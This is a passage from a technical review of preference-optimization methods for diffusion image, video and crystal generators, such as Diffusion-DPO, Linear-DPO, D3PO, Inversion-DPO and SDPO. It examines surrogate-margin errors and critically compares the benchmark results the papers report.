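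The name refers to the weight, which is linear in the margin. The loss is quadratic. Between the two limits it is proportional to $(\hat m - 2.5)^2$, so minimizing it moves the margin toward 2.5. This makes it more like IPO, a language-model method that also penalizes the squared distance from a target margin, than like the unbounded linear loss of Lai and colleagues.

Li and colleagues present the linear weight as more sustained than the sigmoid, but at equal margins this is only partly true.

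| Margin | Sigmoid weight | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

For margins between about 1.8 and 4.6, the linear weight is smaller than the sigmoid weight. Lowering the scale does more to keep updates going than switching to the linear weight. Li and colleagues chose a scale of 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 for the other two models. In the earlier example, a scale of 2,500 gave a margin of 1.75 and a sigmoid weight of 0.15. At 250, the margin is 0.175, and the weight is 0.46 with the sigmoid and 0.47 with the linear function. The moving reference has a similar effect because the margin then measures progress over only about the last 200 updates, but it removes the fixed reference that the DPO derivation depends on.

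The table gives average PickScore and HPSv3 scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts. HPSv3, like PickScore, is a network that predicts human preferences. SD3-M is Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the flow-matching model.

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv3 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv3 | SD3-M, PickScore | SD3-M, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2075 | 3.71 | 0.2229 | 6.66 | 0.2211 | 7.17 |
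| Fine-tuning | 0.2137 | 4.73 | 0.2171 | 6.01 | 0.2196 | 6.97 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2119 | 4.38 | 0.2271 | 7.16 | 0.2227 | 7.79 |
| Linear-DPO | 0.2177 | 5.25 | 0.2283 | 7.16 | 0.2234 | 8.22 |

Linear-DPO is clearly ahead on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL, its lead over Diffusion-DPO is small, and it has no lead on HPSv3. On SD3-M, across 2,532 prompts from three collections, Linear-DPO's image had the higher HPSv3 score in 64 percent of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO. It had the higher CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, in 50 percent.

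It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the linear weight. Li and colleagues compared it with a sigmoid and two asymmetric curves, all rescaled to the same range, and the linear weight reached the highest PickScore. But runs on subsets of the data vary a good deal. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, scales of 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 gave PickScores of 0.2132, 0.2164, 0.2141, 0.2157 and 0.2143. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with the scale, which suggests that differences of 0.002 can arise by chance, and Linear-DPO's lead on SDXL is only 0.0012. Li and colleagues also tuned the scale and chose the best checkpoint for their own method, but used released weights for Diffusion-DPO where available.

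On SD3-M the training data mattered more than the loss. Linear-DPO scored 11.84 on HPSv3 when trained on Pick-a-Pic and 13.62 when trained on 210,008 pairs selected for quality. The original model scored 12.18. With the selected pairs, Linear-DPO beat Diffusion-DPO by 0.35 in one table and 0.78 in another. The second table lists a lower score for Diffusion-DPO on what appears to be the same test.

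### Unequal rewards across noise levels

Linear-DPO keeps the fixed weight constant, but Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) changed it in the conference version of their paper. They first used 5,000 validation pairs to measure how much the trained model improved over its reference at different noise levels. At high noise, where generation starts and the layout of the image forms, the model improved less, and its improvement on the winner exceeded its improvement on the loser less often. Their model had a moving reference, so the size of this imbalance between noise levels may differ in plain Diffusion-DPO.

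Kang and colleagues attribute this to weak learning at high noise. A larger weight can strengthen the gradient there, but part of the weakness is unavoidable because very noisy versions of the two images are nearly indistinguishable.

Their remedy has two parts. It draws high-noise timesteps more often, with probabilities that decay geometrically toward low noise, and it multiplies the margin by

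$$\lambda(t) = 1 + \mathrm{norm}\big(1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}\big),$$

which runs from 1 at low noise to 2 at the highest. For Stable Diffusion it is still only about 1.1 at step 500. The ELBO's weight also nearly doubles between steps 500 and 1,000, so in the upper half of the schedule the new weight happens to move toward the ELBO. It does nothing about the missing weight in the first 100 steps.

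Kang and colleagues combine this with a reference model that they replace with the trained model every 16 to 64 updates, until the model has moved a set distance from the original. They estimate that distance from denoising errors on preferred images, using the same substitution of the noising process as Diffusion-DPO. The estimate is a change in the ELBO on dataset images, so it can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. The 2025 version takes its absolute value.

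On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full method beat Diffusion-DPO in 67 to 70 percent of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores. In the ablations, most of the gain came from the moving reference. PickScore here is on a scale 100 times larger than in the previous table.

| Reference | Change to timesteps | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 21.36 | 0.32 |
| Fixed | Sampling and weight | 21.10 | 0.16 |
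| Moving | None | 21.88 | 0.58 |
| Moving | Sampling only | 21.82 | 0.64 |
| Moving | Sampling and weight | 21.93 | 0.65 |

The timestep changes made the model worse with a fixed reference. With a moving reference, they raised PickScore by 0.05, but each score has a standard error of about 0.03. Adding the new weight to the version that already had the new sampling raised the score by 0.11. With more skewed sampling, the weight raised it by 0.24, from 21.66 to 21.90, but this only brought it back to about the level of uniform sampling. The weight may therefore mostly repair damage that the sampling causes. A run that combines the new weight with uniform sampling would settle this, but Kang and colleagues don't report one.

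The 2025 version measures the same components by average win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. The moving reference raised the win rate from 69.4 to 76.8 percent, adding the new sampling raised it to 77.0 percent, and adding the new weight raised it to 78.8 percent. With a fixed reference, the new sampling alone lowered it to 67.8 percent.

That version also measured how often denoising error improved more for the winner than for the loser over all noise levels. It did so for 48 percent of validation pairs with the released Diffusion-DPO model, no better than guessing, and for 60 percent with the full method. Yet the Diffusion-DPO model's images beat the original model's on PickScore in 78 percent of comparisons. A model can evidently produce higher-scoring images even if its denoising errors don't rank new pairs correctly.

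## Tests in which the true margin is known

The error in the surrogate margin depends on how the ELBO gaps change, and measuring that change is impractical for a large image generator. Two studies compare the surrogate with a more exact quantity in simpler settings. Kawata and colleagues used points in a plane, where simulation can estimate a model's density. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) used pairs of crystals and reversed a known share of the labels. They then tested whether they could recover that share from each kind of margin. Both studies obtain exact margins by reweighting the reference model instead of retraining it.

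### Reweighting the reference

Reweighting defines the aligned model in the same form as the DPO optimum:

$$p_g(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{g(x)} .$$

Here $g$ is a learned function, usually a neural network that takes a finished output and returns one number. As in DPO, $\log Z$ cancels between winner and loser, so the true margin is $g(x^w) - g(x^l)$. Computing it requires no paths, ELBO, noise draws or reference density.

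For some simple distributions, the whole reweighted model can be written as a formula. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the fact that a mixture of Gaussians reweighted by a linear or quadratic reward is again a mixture of Gaussians. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) has an example with three equally weighted Gaussians in a plane, centered horizontally at −3, 0 and 3, and a reward that rises by 0.5 per unit to the right. Reweighting moves each Gaussian 0.5 to the right and changes their weights to 3.9, 17.5 and 78.6 percent. Adding diffusion noise still leaves a mixture of Gaussians, so the best possible denoiser is also known at every noise level.

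Outside such cases, $g$ has to be trained on the preference pairs, which makes it the kind of separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. The exact margin is also that of $p_g$, not of a network fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO.

Sampling from $p_g$ is another difficulty. A sampler can keep the reference network and add a correction to its score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy samples. At a noisy point $x_t$, the correction is

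$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{g(x_0)} \mid x_t\big],$$

where the average is over the finished outputs that the reference would produce from $x_t$. It steers generation toward regions from which outputs with a high $g$ are more likely. Kawata and colleagues estimate this average by simulating many continuations. Okabe and colleagues instead train a network to predict $g$ from $x_t$ and use it to choose among 32 candidates at each step. This network learns the average of $g$, not the logarithm of the average of $e^g$. If $g$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the first is 0 and the second is 0.43. Reweighting therefore makes the margins exact but leaves an approximation in the sampling.

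### Direct optimization on two Gaussians

Kawata and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0). Of any two points, the winner was the one closer to (2.5, 0). Their method learns $g$ in rounds:

1. Draw points from the reference model.
2. For each point, compute how the DPO loss would change if the aligned model put slightly more probability there. This requires only $g$ and the sampled points.
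3. Combine the result with those of earlier rounds in a weighted average.
4. Train a network to reproduce the new $g$, and repeat.

The DPO coefficient was 0.1, and an additional KL penalty with strength 0.04 kept the distribution near the reference. Without that penalty, the problem would have no finite optimum, because the closer point is always preferred and larger margins always lower the loss. The target distribution therefore has no simple formula in this test, unlike in the linear-reward example.

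The table compares the result with two runs of Diffusion-DPO. "Surrogate loss" is the quantity Diffusion-DPO minimizes, which Kawata and colleagues call an approximate upper bound.

| | Reference | Diffusion-DPO, no regularization | Diffusion-DPO, regularized | Direct optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | – | 50 | 200 | – |
| True DPO loss | 0.346 | 0.340 | 0.343 | 0.328 |
| Surrogate loss | – | 0.311 | 0.337 | – |
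| Mean distance from target | 3.256 | 3.011 | 3.303 | 2.022 |
| Time (seconds) | – | 585 | 2,280 | 1,320 |
| GPU memory | – | 6.54% | 6.54% | 8.75% |

The reference loss is $\frac{1}{2}\log 2$ instead of $\log 2$ because the average runs over all ordered pairs of points, and only half of them have the winner first.

In both Diffusion-DPO runs, the surrogate loss was below the true loss. If every pair had the same margin, the true loss of 0.340 would correspond to a margin of 0.26 and the surrogate loss of 0.311 to a margin of 1.5. The surrogate loss therefore made training look much more successful than it was. Without regularization, the true loss later rose as training continued.

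The surrogate loss is below the true loss here, so it is not an upper bound, which agrees with the two-path counterexample. Kawata and colleagues attribute the reversed order to using the noising process in place of the model's own paths. They conclude that the bound may be too loose, but a loose upper bound would still lie above the true loss.

Their true loss is itself an estimate, because even this small diffusion model has no formula for its density. They estimated the density ratio at each point from 100 samples per model, and they warn that this makes the values numerically unstable. By Jensen's inequality, random errors in the log ratios raise the estimated loss on average. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole reversal in the unregularized run. The Jensen gap is at most one eighth of the variance, so the errors in the margins would need a standard deviation of about 7 before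 multiplication by 0.1. In the regularized run, where the two losses differ by only 0.006, a standard deviation of about 3 would be enough.

The reversal also doesn't show which step is at fault. The implementation used a constant timestep weight of 0.5, and Kawata and colleagues left time-varying weights to future work. For their noise schedule divided into 100 steps, the ELBO's weight is about 0.11 at most noise levels. They don't specify the value of the factor $T$ in the loss. If $T$ was 100, the constant weight made the surrogate margin several times too large, which could push the surrogate loss below the true loss without any error from the noising process. If $T$ was 10, the length of the process in their time units, the constant weight made the margin too small.

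Direct optimization reached the lowest true loss and moved the samples much closer to the target. The distance to the target is useful evidence because it is computed from samples, without a density estimate. For the regularized Diffusion-DPO run, this distance differs from the reference model's by no more than sampling error. But the comparison doesn't control for how far each run moved from the reference model. The two Diffusion-DPO runs also used different learning rates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of regularization.

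The computing times are hard to compare as well. The times for Diffusion-DPO include repeatedly estimating the true loss, which ordinary training would not need. The time for direct optimization covers learning $g$ but not sampling. With 50 denoising steps and 30,000 simulated continuations at each, one generated point takes about 38 million network evaluations, compared with 50 for the reference model. Approximating the correction with another network would reduce that number.

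Kawata and colleagues also applied the method to 32-by-32-pixel pictures of butterflies, with a preference for light colors, and to rotated brain scans, with a preference for upright ones. In both cases, the DPO loss fell and the images changed in the intended direction. These tests did not include Diffusion-DPO. For the butterflies, the sampler multiplied $g$ by five and updated the correction only every tenth step, so it did not sample from the distribution fitted in training.

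### Estimating densities from samples

A third way to avoid the ELBO is to estimate the density of the trained model itself. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) does this for generators that need only a few steps per image and can therefore produce many samples during training. For each pair, it draws samples from the trained and the reference model and measures how densely each model's samples surround the winner and the loser. The four density estimates go into the ordinary DPO loss.

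This loss provably converges to the true DPO loss as the number of samples $N$ grows, provided that the neighborhood size $h$ shrinks and $N h^d$ goes to infinity, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. These conditions are easy to satisfy in one dimension. The experiment tested four generators on a Gaussian mixture with choices drawn from a known Bradley–Terry reward, so the correct distribution was known. All four came within a KL divergence of about 0.003 of it. This shows that DPO with good density estimates can recover the right distribution, but the experiment did not include a Diffusion-DPO model for comparison.

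The condition cannot be met in practice for images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes an image as 16,384 numbers, so with a neighborhood size of 0.5, $N$ would have to be far larger than $2^{16{,}384}$. Lee and colleagues therefore compare images by the features a pretrained network extracts. This gives a usable training signal, but the margin then describes the density of features rather than of images.

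### Reversed labels in crystal comparisons

Okabe and colleagues worked with DiffCSP, a diffusion model that generates a crystal's lattice, atom positions and atom types. In each of 2,714 pairs of crystals, they labeled the one with the flatter electronic band, according to a computed score, as the winner. They then reversed 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels at random and tried to recover the share of reversed labels from the corrupted labels alone.

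The method assumes that a label agrees with the underlying preference except when someone has reversed it. If $\rho$ is the share of reversed labels, $m$ the margin in favor of the recorded winner and $s$ a scale fitted to the data, the probability of the recorded label is

$$(1-\rho)\,\sigma(s\,m) + \rho\,\sigma(-s\,m) .$$

A label that contradicts a large margin is evidence of a reversal, whereas one that contradicts a small margin can occur simply because the two images are nearly tied. The estimate of $\rho$ therefore depends on large margins having the right sign.

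For the exact margin, Okabe and colleagues trained $g$, a copy of the DiffCSP network that outputs a single number, to rank the pairs. They computed the surrogate margin from denoising errors. They used the same pairs and estimation procedure for both, and always computed margins on pairs left out of training.

| True share reversed | Estimate from exact margin | Estimate from surrogate margin |
|---|---|---|
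| 0 | 0.016 | 0.211 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.311 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.383 |

The surrogate estimates are too high by 0.18 to 0.21 throughout, and their 95 percent intervals never contain the true share. The intervals from the exact margin contain it at all three nonzero shares, although the estimate is still 0.078 too high when 20 percent of labels are reversed. The margin $g(x^w) - g(x^l)$ is exact only in the sense that it is the reweighted model's margin without approximation, and a $g$ trained on corrupted labels can still rank crystals wrongly.

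When no labels were reversed, the method gave 193 pairs a probability above 95 percent of being reversed if it used the surrogate margin. With the exact margin, it gave no pair a probability above 33 percent. When the estimated share of reversed labels is 0.211, a pair gets a probability above 95 percent only if its label contradicts a scaled margin of about 4.3 or more. So about 7 percent of the surrogate margins were both large and wrong.

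The exact margin was also far from perfect at detecting individual reversals. When 5 percent of labels were reversed, only about a third of the pairs it ranked as most suspicious were actual reversals, though this was 6.6 times the share in a random selection.

### Noise, a loose bound or a poorly trained network

The implications of these results depend on whether the surrogate margins were wrong because of random noise, a loose ELBO bound, or a fine-tuned network that had not learned the preference. In their supplement, Okabe and colleagues define the surrogate margin with one random timestep per crystal and one noise draw for each of its three parts, and they use the same draws for the trained and reference networks. They say the margin in this test is computed from the denoising error at a single step and mention no averaging, so each margin almost certainly uses one draw per crystal.

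They don't say which trained network supplied these margins. The definition requires a fine-tuned generator, and elsewhere in the study they fine-tuned DiffCSP with Diffusion-DPO on expert labels. The surrogate test used the same division of the pairs into five parts, so the margins most likely came from generators that were each fine-tuned on four parts and tested on the fifth, but this is an inference.

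Noise can produce this pattern if its size varies. If the noise were Gaussian with the same variance for every pair, and the noiseless margins all had the same size, a smaller $s$ would account for it completely and the estimated share would stay at zero. But with single-step margins, some timesteps give much larger error differences than others. No single scale fits them all, so the largest wrong margins look like reversed labels.

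The surrogate in this test would also differ from the ELBO even with unlimited draws. Okabe and colleagues average the error within each of the crystal's three parts before adding the parts together, but a log-probability requires summing within each part. A crystal with 10 atoms has 9 lattice numbers and 1,000 atom-type numbers, so averaging gives each lattice number 111 times the weight of each atom-type number. They also acknowledge that the coordinate term has no meaningful absolute scale. Fitting one overall $s$ doesn't correct the proportions among the parts.

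Another result suggests that poor generalization contributes. On part of the expert labels, the surrogate margin gave an estimated share of 0.068 for pairs used in training and 0.304 for pairs left out. Noise and a loose bound affect both groups, although they matter less where training has made the margins large. We would expect this difference if the network had fitted its training pairs without learning to rank new ones. In that case, its true margin on new pairs could be wrong too, and computing the likelihood exactly would not help. Kang and colleagues found that a Diffusion-DPO image model ranked new pairs no better than chance, which could also reflect either poor generalization or errors in the surrogate margin.

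Averaging several hundred draws from the same network would show how much of the error is noise. Separating error caused by a loose bound from error caused by the network's poor ranking would also require the network's actual log-probabilities for at least some crystals. The published comparison includes neither, so it shows that single-draw surrogate margins are unsuitable for finding mislabeled pairs but doesn't measure how much of the error comes from the ELBO.

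That failure can change a scientific conclusion. For 3,504 expert votes about band flatness, the estimated share of reversed labels was 5 percent with the exact margin and 20 percent with the surrogate margin. About 21 percent of the votes disagreed with the computed score. Mistakes could explain nearly all of this disagreement under the surrogate estimate, but under the exact estimate most of it must have another cause. Okabe and colleagues argue that the experts share a criterion the score lacks. The true share of mistakes in these votes is unknown.

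The generators differed much less than the margins did. In blind comparisons, one of the study's authors chose between crystals from the original DiffCSP and crystals from a model trained on the expert votes. The table gives the trained model's share of wins, excluding ties.

| Expert votes used | Diffusion-DPO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.0% (44 of 80) | 54.7% (122 of 223) |
| Quality-controlled | 60.5% (46 of 76) | 64.9% (150 of 231) |

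The 95 percent intervals for Diffusion-DPO are more than 20 percentage points wide, and both include 50 percent. The comparison is therefore too small to show whether exact margins lead to better crystals.

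## Experiments that replace the approximate path

Diffusion-DPO makes its noisy images by adding random noise to a finished image, although its derivation requires samples from the path posterior. D3PO avoids the mismatch by recording the path while the model generates an image. Inversion-DPO and two related methods reconstruct a path by running the sampler backwards, and SDPO keeps the random noise but reweights the loss. Each method changes more than the path, which makes its results hard to interpret.

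### Keeping the path that the model took

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, introduced D3PO. The model generates two images for a prompt in 20 random reverse steps and stores every intermediate version. A person picks the better image, and training goes through the stored steps one at a time with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_t^w - \ell_t^l]\big).$$

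Here $\ell_t$ is the single-step log ratio from the derivation, evaluated at the stored $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$.

D3PO does not need the noising process because a stored path, given its final image, is a draw from the path posterior of the model that generated it. Averaged over the steps, its loss is essentially $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$, the valid upper bound on the path loss that is unavailable for images from a fixed dataset. D3PO's $\beta$ takes the place of $\beta T$, so its setting of 0.1 with 20 steps corresponds to a path-level coefficient of 0.005. The match is inexact because the stored paths come from a slightly older model after the first update, and because both images in a pair start from the same noise, which makes their paths dependent.

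Yang and colleagues derive this loss differently. They treat denoising as a series of decisions and assume that every step toward the preferred image is better than the corresponding step toward the other. Training on single steps also saves memory. They estimate that updating through a whole path would take more than 100 GB.

The drawback is that D3PO needs a constant supply of new images and labels. To improve how well images match their prompts, the group generated two images for each of 4,000 prompts in each of 10 rounds, and 16 people compared them, for a total of 80,000 images and 40,000 comparisons. On 300 test prompts, raters chose D3PO's image 55.7 percent of the time and the original model's 14.7 percent of the time. Otherwise they chose images from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images or from a method that weights training images by reward.

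*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao et al., 2024), a survey, identifies the source of the noisy images as the main difference between D3PO and Diffusion-DPO. Comparing the two methods on the same images would therefore be a good test of the path, but the D3PO experiments did not include Diffusion-DPO.

### Running the sampler backwards

A fixed dataset contains no stored paths. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, reconstruct one for each image with DDIM inversion. DDIM is a deterministic sampler, so in principle one can retrace the route from an image to its starting noise. A step of the inversion is

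$$\frac{x_t}{\alpha_t} = \frac{x_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t} - \frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}\right) \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}, t-1).$$

Exact inversion would use the prediction at $x_t$, but $x_t$ is the unknown, so the method uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ and assumes the two predictions are nearly the same. The resulting error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, so 80 steps leave about a quarter of the error of 20. Li and colleagues concede in their limitations section that the assumption needs many steps and that the effect of inversion errors on training is unclear, although they describe the method as eliminating approximation error.

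The path posterior in the Diffusion-DPO derivation is a distribution over random paths, and for a well-trained network it is close to the noising process. Even a perfect inversion replaces this distribution with a single smooth path, so for the random sampler it may be a worse approximation than the noising process. Inversion suits a deterministic sampler better, but then the reverse steps have no ordinary densities, so the log ratios are undefined. Inversion-DPO takes its path from the deterministic sampler and its densities from the random one.

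### A loss with two terms

Diffusion-DPO's margin contains four denoising errors. Inversion-DPO's contains two squared differences between the networks' predictions. With

$$D_t = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|^2,$$

the printed loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t \big[D_t^w - D_t^l\big]\Big).$$

The reduction comes from assuming that $x_{t-1}$ is exactly what the trained model would produce from $x_t$. The trained model's log-density is then a constant, and the reference model's falls as the squared distance between the two predictions grows. This makes $\ell_t$ equal to $D_t$ times a positive factor, which the method drops. Each term still needs a prediction from both networks, so the shorter formula does not by itself reduce the number of network runs.

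However, the method uses the reference model for the inversion. On such a path, $x_{t-1}$ is what the reference would produce, and the same calculation gives $\ell_t$ the opposite sign. The printed formula therefore rewards the trained model for moving away from the reference on the winner's path, in any direction, even one that spoils the image. The paper's diagram instead shows predictions staying close to the winner's noise and diverging from the loser's, which fits a path from the reference model.

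With either sign, the gradient is zero at the start of training, when the trained model equals the reference and every $D_t$ is at its minimum of zero. A working implementation therefore needs another source of signal. It could use the noise recorded during inversion as the target. At the start, this noise differs from the reference's prediction at $x_t$ only by the error that the method assumes is negligible.

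### Speed and scores

The claimed speed-up of more than two times is in training steps. On Stable Diffusion XL, Inversion-DPO with 20 inversion steps reached a PickScore of 0.2247 after 1,000 training steps, while the group's own Diffusion-DPO run took 2,000 steps to reach 0.2245. The group reports a speed-up of more than four times with 80 inversion steps.

These figures exclude inversion. Inverting both images in a pair adds 40 network runs at 20 steps per image and 160 at 80 steps, while Diffusion-DPO uses only four runs per pair in total. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra inference increases training time. Their Diffusion-DPO run, on two GPUs, also scored below the released model's 0.227, so the speed-up is measured against a weak baseline.

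The next table gives PickScore and a network's rating of visual appeal. In the row marked "one timestep", Inversion-DPO draws a single random step from the inverted path, as Diffusion-DPO does from the noising process. The full version trains along the whole path.

| Method | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, appeal | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.223 | 6.07 | 0.207 | 5.61 |
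| D3PO | 0.223 | 5.99 | – | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.227 | 6.05 | 0.212 | 5.73 |
| Inversion-DPO, one timestep | 0.228 | 6.11 | 0.212 | 5.73 |
| Inversion-DPO, full | 0.232 | 6.24 | 0.212 | 5.74 |

The one-timestep version comes closest to isolating the effect of the path, although it also changes the loss. It raises PickScore by 0.001 on Stable Diffusion XL and not at all on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of the improvement on Stable Diffusion XL appears only with training along the whole path, which gives the network more signal from every pair. Extra training signal also confounds the test of inversion accuracy. PickScore rose from 0.228 with 20 inversion steps to 0.229 with 40 and 0.232 with 80, but more steps mean more points to train on.

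Ten participants compared images for how well they matched the prompt. They chose Inversion-DPO over the original Stable Diffusion XL 66.5 percent of the time and over Diffusion-DPO 72.7 percent of the time. The larger win over Diffusion-DPO is odd, because Diffusion-DPO scores higher than the original model on both PickScore and CLIP.

### Inversion with the original four terms

Two methods from another group keep Diffusion-DPO's four denoising errors but take the noise from inversion. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, invert each image in about 10 steps to get $x_t$, then compute the noise that connects it to the image,

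$$\tau_t = \frac{x_t - \alpha_t x_0}{\sigma_t}.$$

The four denoising errors measure how well the networks predict $\tau_t$ instead of random noise. This gives a usable gradient from the start but loses the link to the evidence lower bound (ELBO), because the average margin equals a difference in ELBO gains only when the noise comes from the noising process.

*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the same group's second method, SmPO, which adds a correction called ReNoise. ReNoise repeats the last inversion step using the prediction at the estimated $x_t$, which directly addresses the assumption that neighboring predictions are equal. SmPO also labels the pairs with PickScore and reduces the margin when the two scores are close. The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as these parts are added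 one at a time. PickScore is multiplied by 100, and HPS is an earlier version of HPSv3.

| Training | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | 25.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 21.64 | 28.60 |
| Diffusion-DPO with inversion | 21.72 | 28.71 |
| With ReNoise added | 21.87 | 29.01 |
| With smoothed labels added | 22.08 | 29.31 |

Inversion raises PickScore by 0.43 over Diffusion-DPO, but supervised fine-tuning achieves most of that gain using only the winners and ordinary random noise. The gain is therefore weaker evidence for a better path than it appears. InPO's main runs on this model started from a fine-tuned version. If SmPO's runs did too, inversion added only 0.08.

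In a cleaner comparison, InPO scored 21.76 when starting from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 21.27 for Diffusion-DPO. Starting from the fine-tuned model raised its score to 21.89. The number of inversion steps made little difference, as the fine-tuned version scored 21.83 with three steps and 21.96 with 30. A three-step inversion is crude, so an accurate path seems to matter less than noise that depends on the image.

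The path posterior is conditional on the prompt, so inversion should be more accurate when the network receives the prompt. SmPO scored higher with the prompt (22.08 against 21.78), but InPO scored slightly higher without it (21.89 against 21.84).

Lower variance could explain much of the gain. A network can predict inversion noise much more easily than random noise, so the errors should be smaller and vary less between draws. That would shrink the Jensen gap even if the inverted path were no closer to the path posterior. Averaging over many random noise draws for each pair in ordinary Diffusion-DPO would test this explanation, since it reduces the variance without changing the source of the noise.

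Both methods also reportedly take far fewer GPU hours, including inversion: 57.6 for InPO and 41.3 for SmPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO. The baseline figure calls for caution because the InPO comparison lists it for H800 chips, while the SmPO comparison lists the same figure for the slower A800. InPO was also trained for only 400 steps with half the usual batch size, so the totals measure complete training schedules, not the time each method takes to reach the same quality.

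### Reweighting the random noise

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, keep Diffusion-DPO's noisy images and try to measure how well they fit the model. For each step they compute

$$w(t) = \frac{p_{\theta,t}(x_{t-1})}{q_t(x_{t-1})},$$

the density of the model's reverse step divided by that of $q_t$, the reverse step given the clean image. This $w(t)$ is unrelated to the ELBO weight $w_t$.

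They followed the model's step densities while training the video generator CogVideoX-2B with Diffusion-DPO.

- At steps 0 to 100, where there is least noise, the densities fluctuated and often fell for both winners and losers.
- At steps 500 to 600, they changed steadily, and the winners' densities stayed clearly above the losers'.
- At steps 900 to 1,000, both rose but remained close together.

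The ratio $w(t)$ was low near step 0 and leveled off at about one between steps 500 and 600. Yang and colleagues conclude that the middle steps are the most useful for learning preferences. They are less consistent about the highest noise levels, writing in one passage that the ratio levels off there and in another that it is small.

The ratio $w(t)$ can be low even when the noising process is a good substitute for the path posterior. With equal variances, the average logarithm of $w(t)$ is minus the denoising error times the ELBO weight. Both factors are largest at low noise, so the ratio would typically be low there even for a perfect network, since only the denominator is conditioned on the clean image. But for a perfect network with small steps, the noising process matches the path posterior, and the correct weight is one everywhere.

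The exact importance weight, which would correct for sampling from the noising process, covers the whole path:

$$\frac{p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}{q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)} = \frac{1}{p_\theta(x_0)} \cdot \frac{p(x_T)\, p_\theta(x_0 \mid x_1)}{q(x_T \mid x_0)} \prod_{t=2}^{T} w(t).$$

This needs the product of all the single-step ratios, and also $p_\theta(x_0)$, the probability that the method is designed to avoid computing. The product is extremely unstable. A thousand ratios of 0.99 would multiply to about 0.00004, and a thousand ratios of 1.01 to about 21,000. Using $w(t)$ to correct a single step would not work either, because the numerator would have to be conditional on $x_0$ and the weight would need a further factor for $x_t$.

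Clipping stabilizes the weights but reintroduces bias. In the original two-path example, the path posterior gives the paths probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the noising process gives each 0.5, so the exact weights are 1.6 and 0.4. These weights change the average log ratio from −0.22 to the correct 0.19. Clipping them to between 0.8 and 1.2 gives −0.08, which removes only about a third of the error.

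The group built two losses from the ratio. DPO-C&M (for clipping and masking) multiplies Diffusion-DPO's loss at each draw by $w(t)$, clipped to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for a constant $\varepsilon$. As printed, this can't mask a timestep completely, because the weight never falls below $1-\varepsilon$. SDPO puts a clipped weight based on $1/w(t)$ inside the log-sigmoid, using the larger of the winner's and the loser's values. This weight multiplies the margin in the main text but divides it in the appendix, so the two versions treat steps with a low ratio in opposite ways. In their limitations section, Yang and colleagues call the weights proxies that may not fully capture how the model changes.

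### Results on video models

The group trained CogVideoX-2B on 10,000 pairs of its own videos, ranked by people. The table gives total scores on VBench, which rates 16 aspects of generated video.

| Model | Original | Diffusion-DPO | DPO-C&M | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, 500 training steps | 80.91 | 81.16 | 81.37 | 81.53 |
| CogVideoX-2B, 1,000 training steps | 80.91 | 67.28 | 81.46 | 81.68 |
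| CogVideoX-5B | 81.91 | 82.02 | 82.17 | 82.28 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 84.26 | 84.41 | 84.54 | 84.78 |

At 500 steps, SDPO leads Diffusion-DPO by 0.37 points and DPO-C&M leads it by 0.21. At 1,000 steps, Diffusion-DPO collapses while the other two keep improving. People also ranked videos from the four versions of CogVideoX-2B for 200 prompts. SDPO came first for 67 percent of the prompts, DPO-C&M for 29 percent, and Diffusion-DPO and the original model for the remaining 4 percent combined.

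SDPO and DPO-C&M used $\beta = 0.02$ and Diffusion-DPO used $\beta = 2$, so the methods differ in $\beta$ by a factor of 100 as well as in their weights. In a separate test, Diffusion-DPO worked best near $\beta = 1$ and did worse than the original model at very small values, while SDPO's results varied little. The smaller $\beta$ alone therefore doesn't explain SDPO's stability. The clipped weights are not an obvious explanation either, because they change the loss only slightly unless $\varepsilon$ is large.

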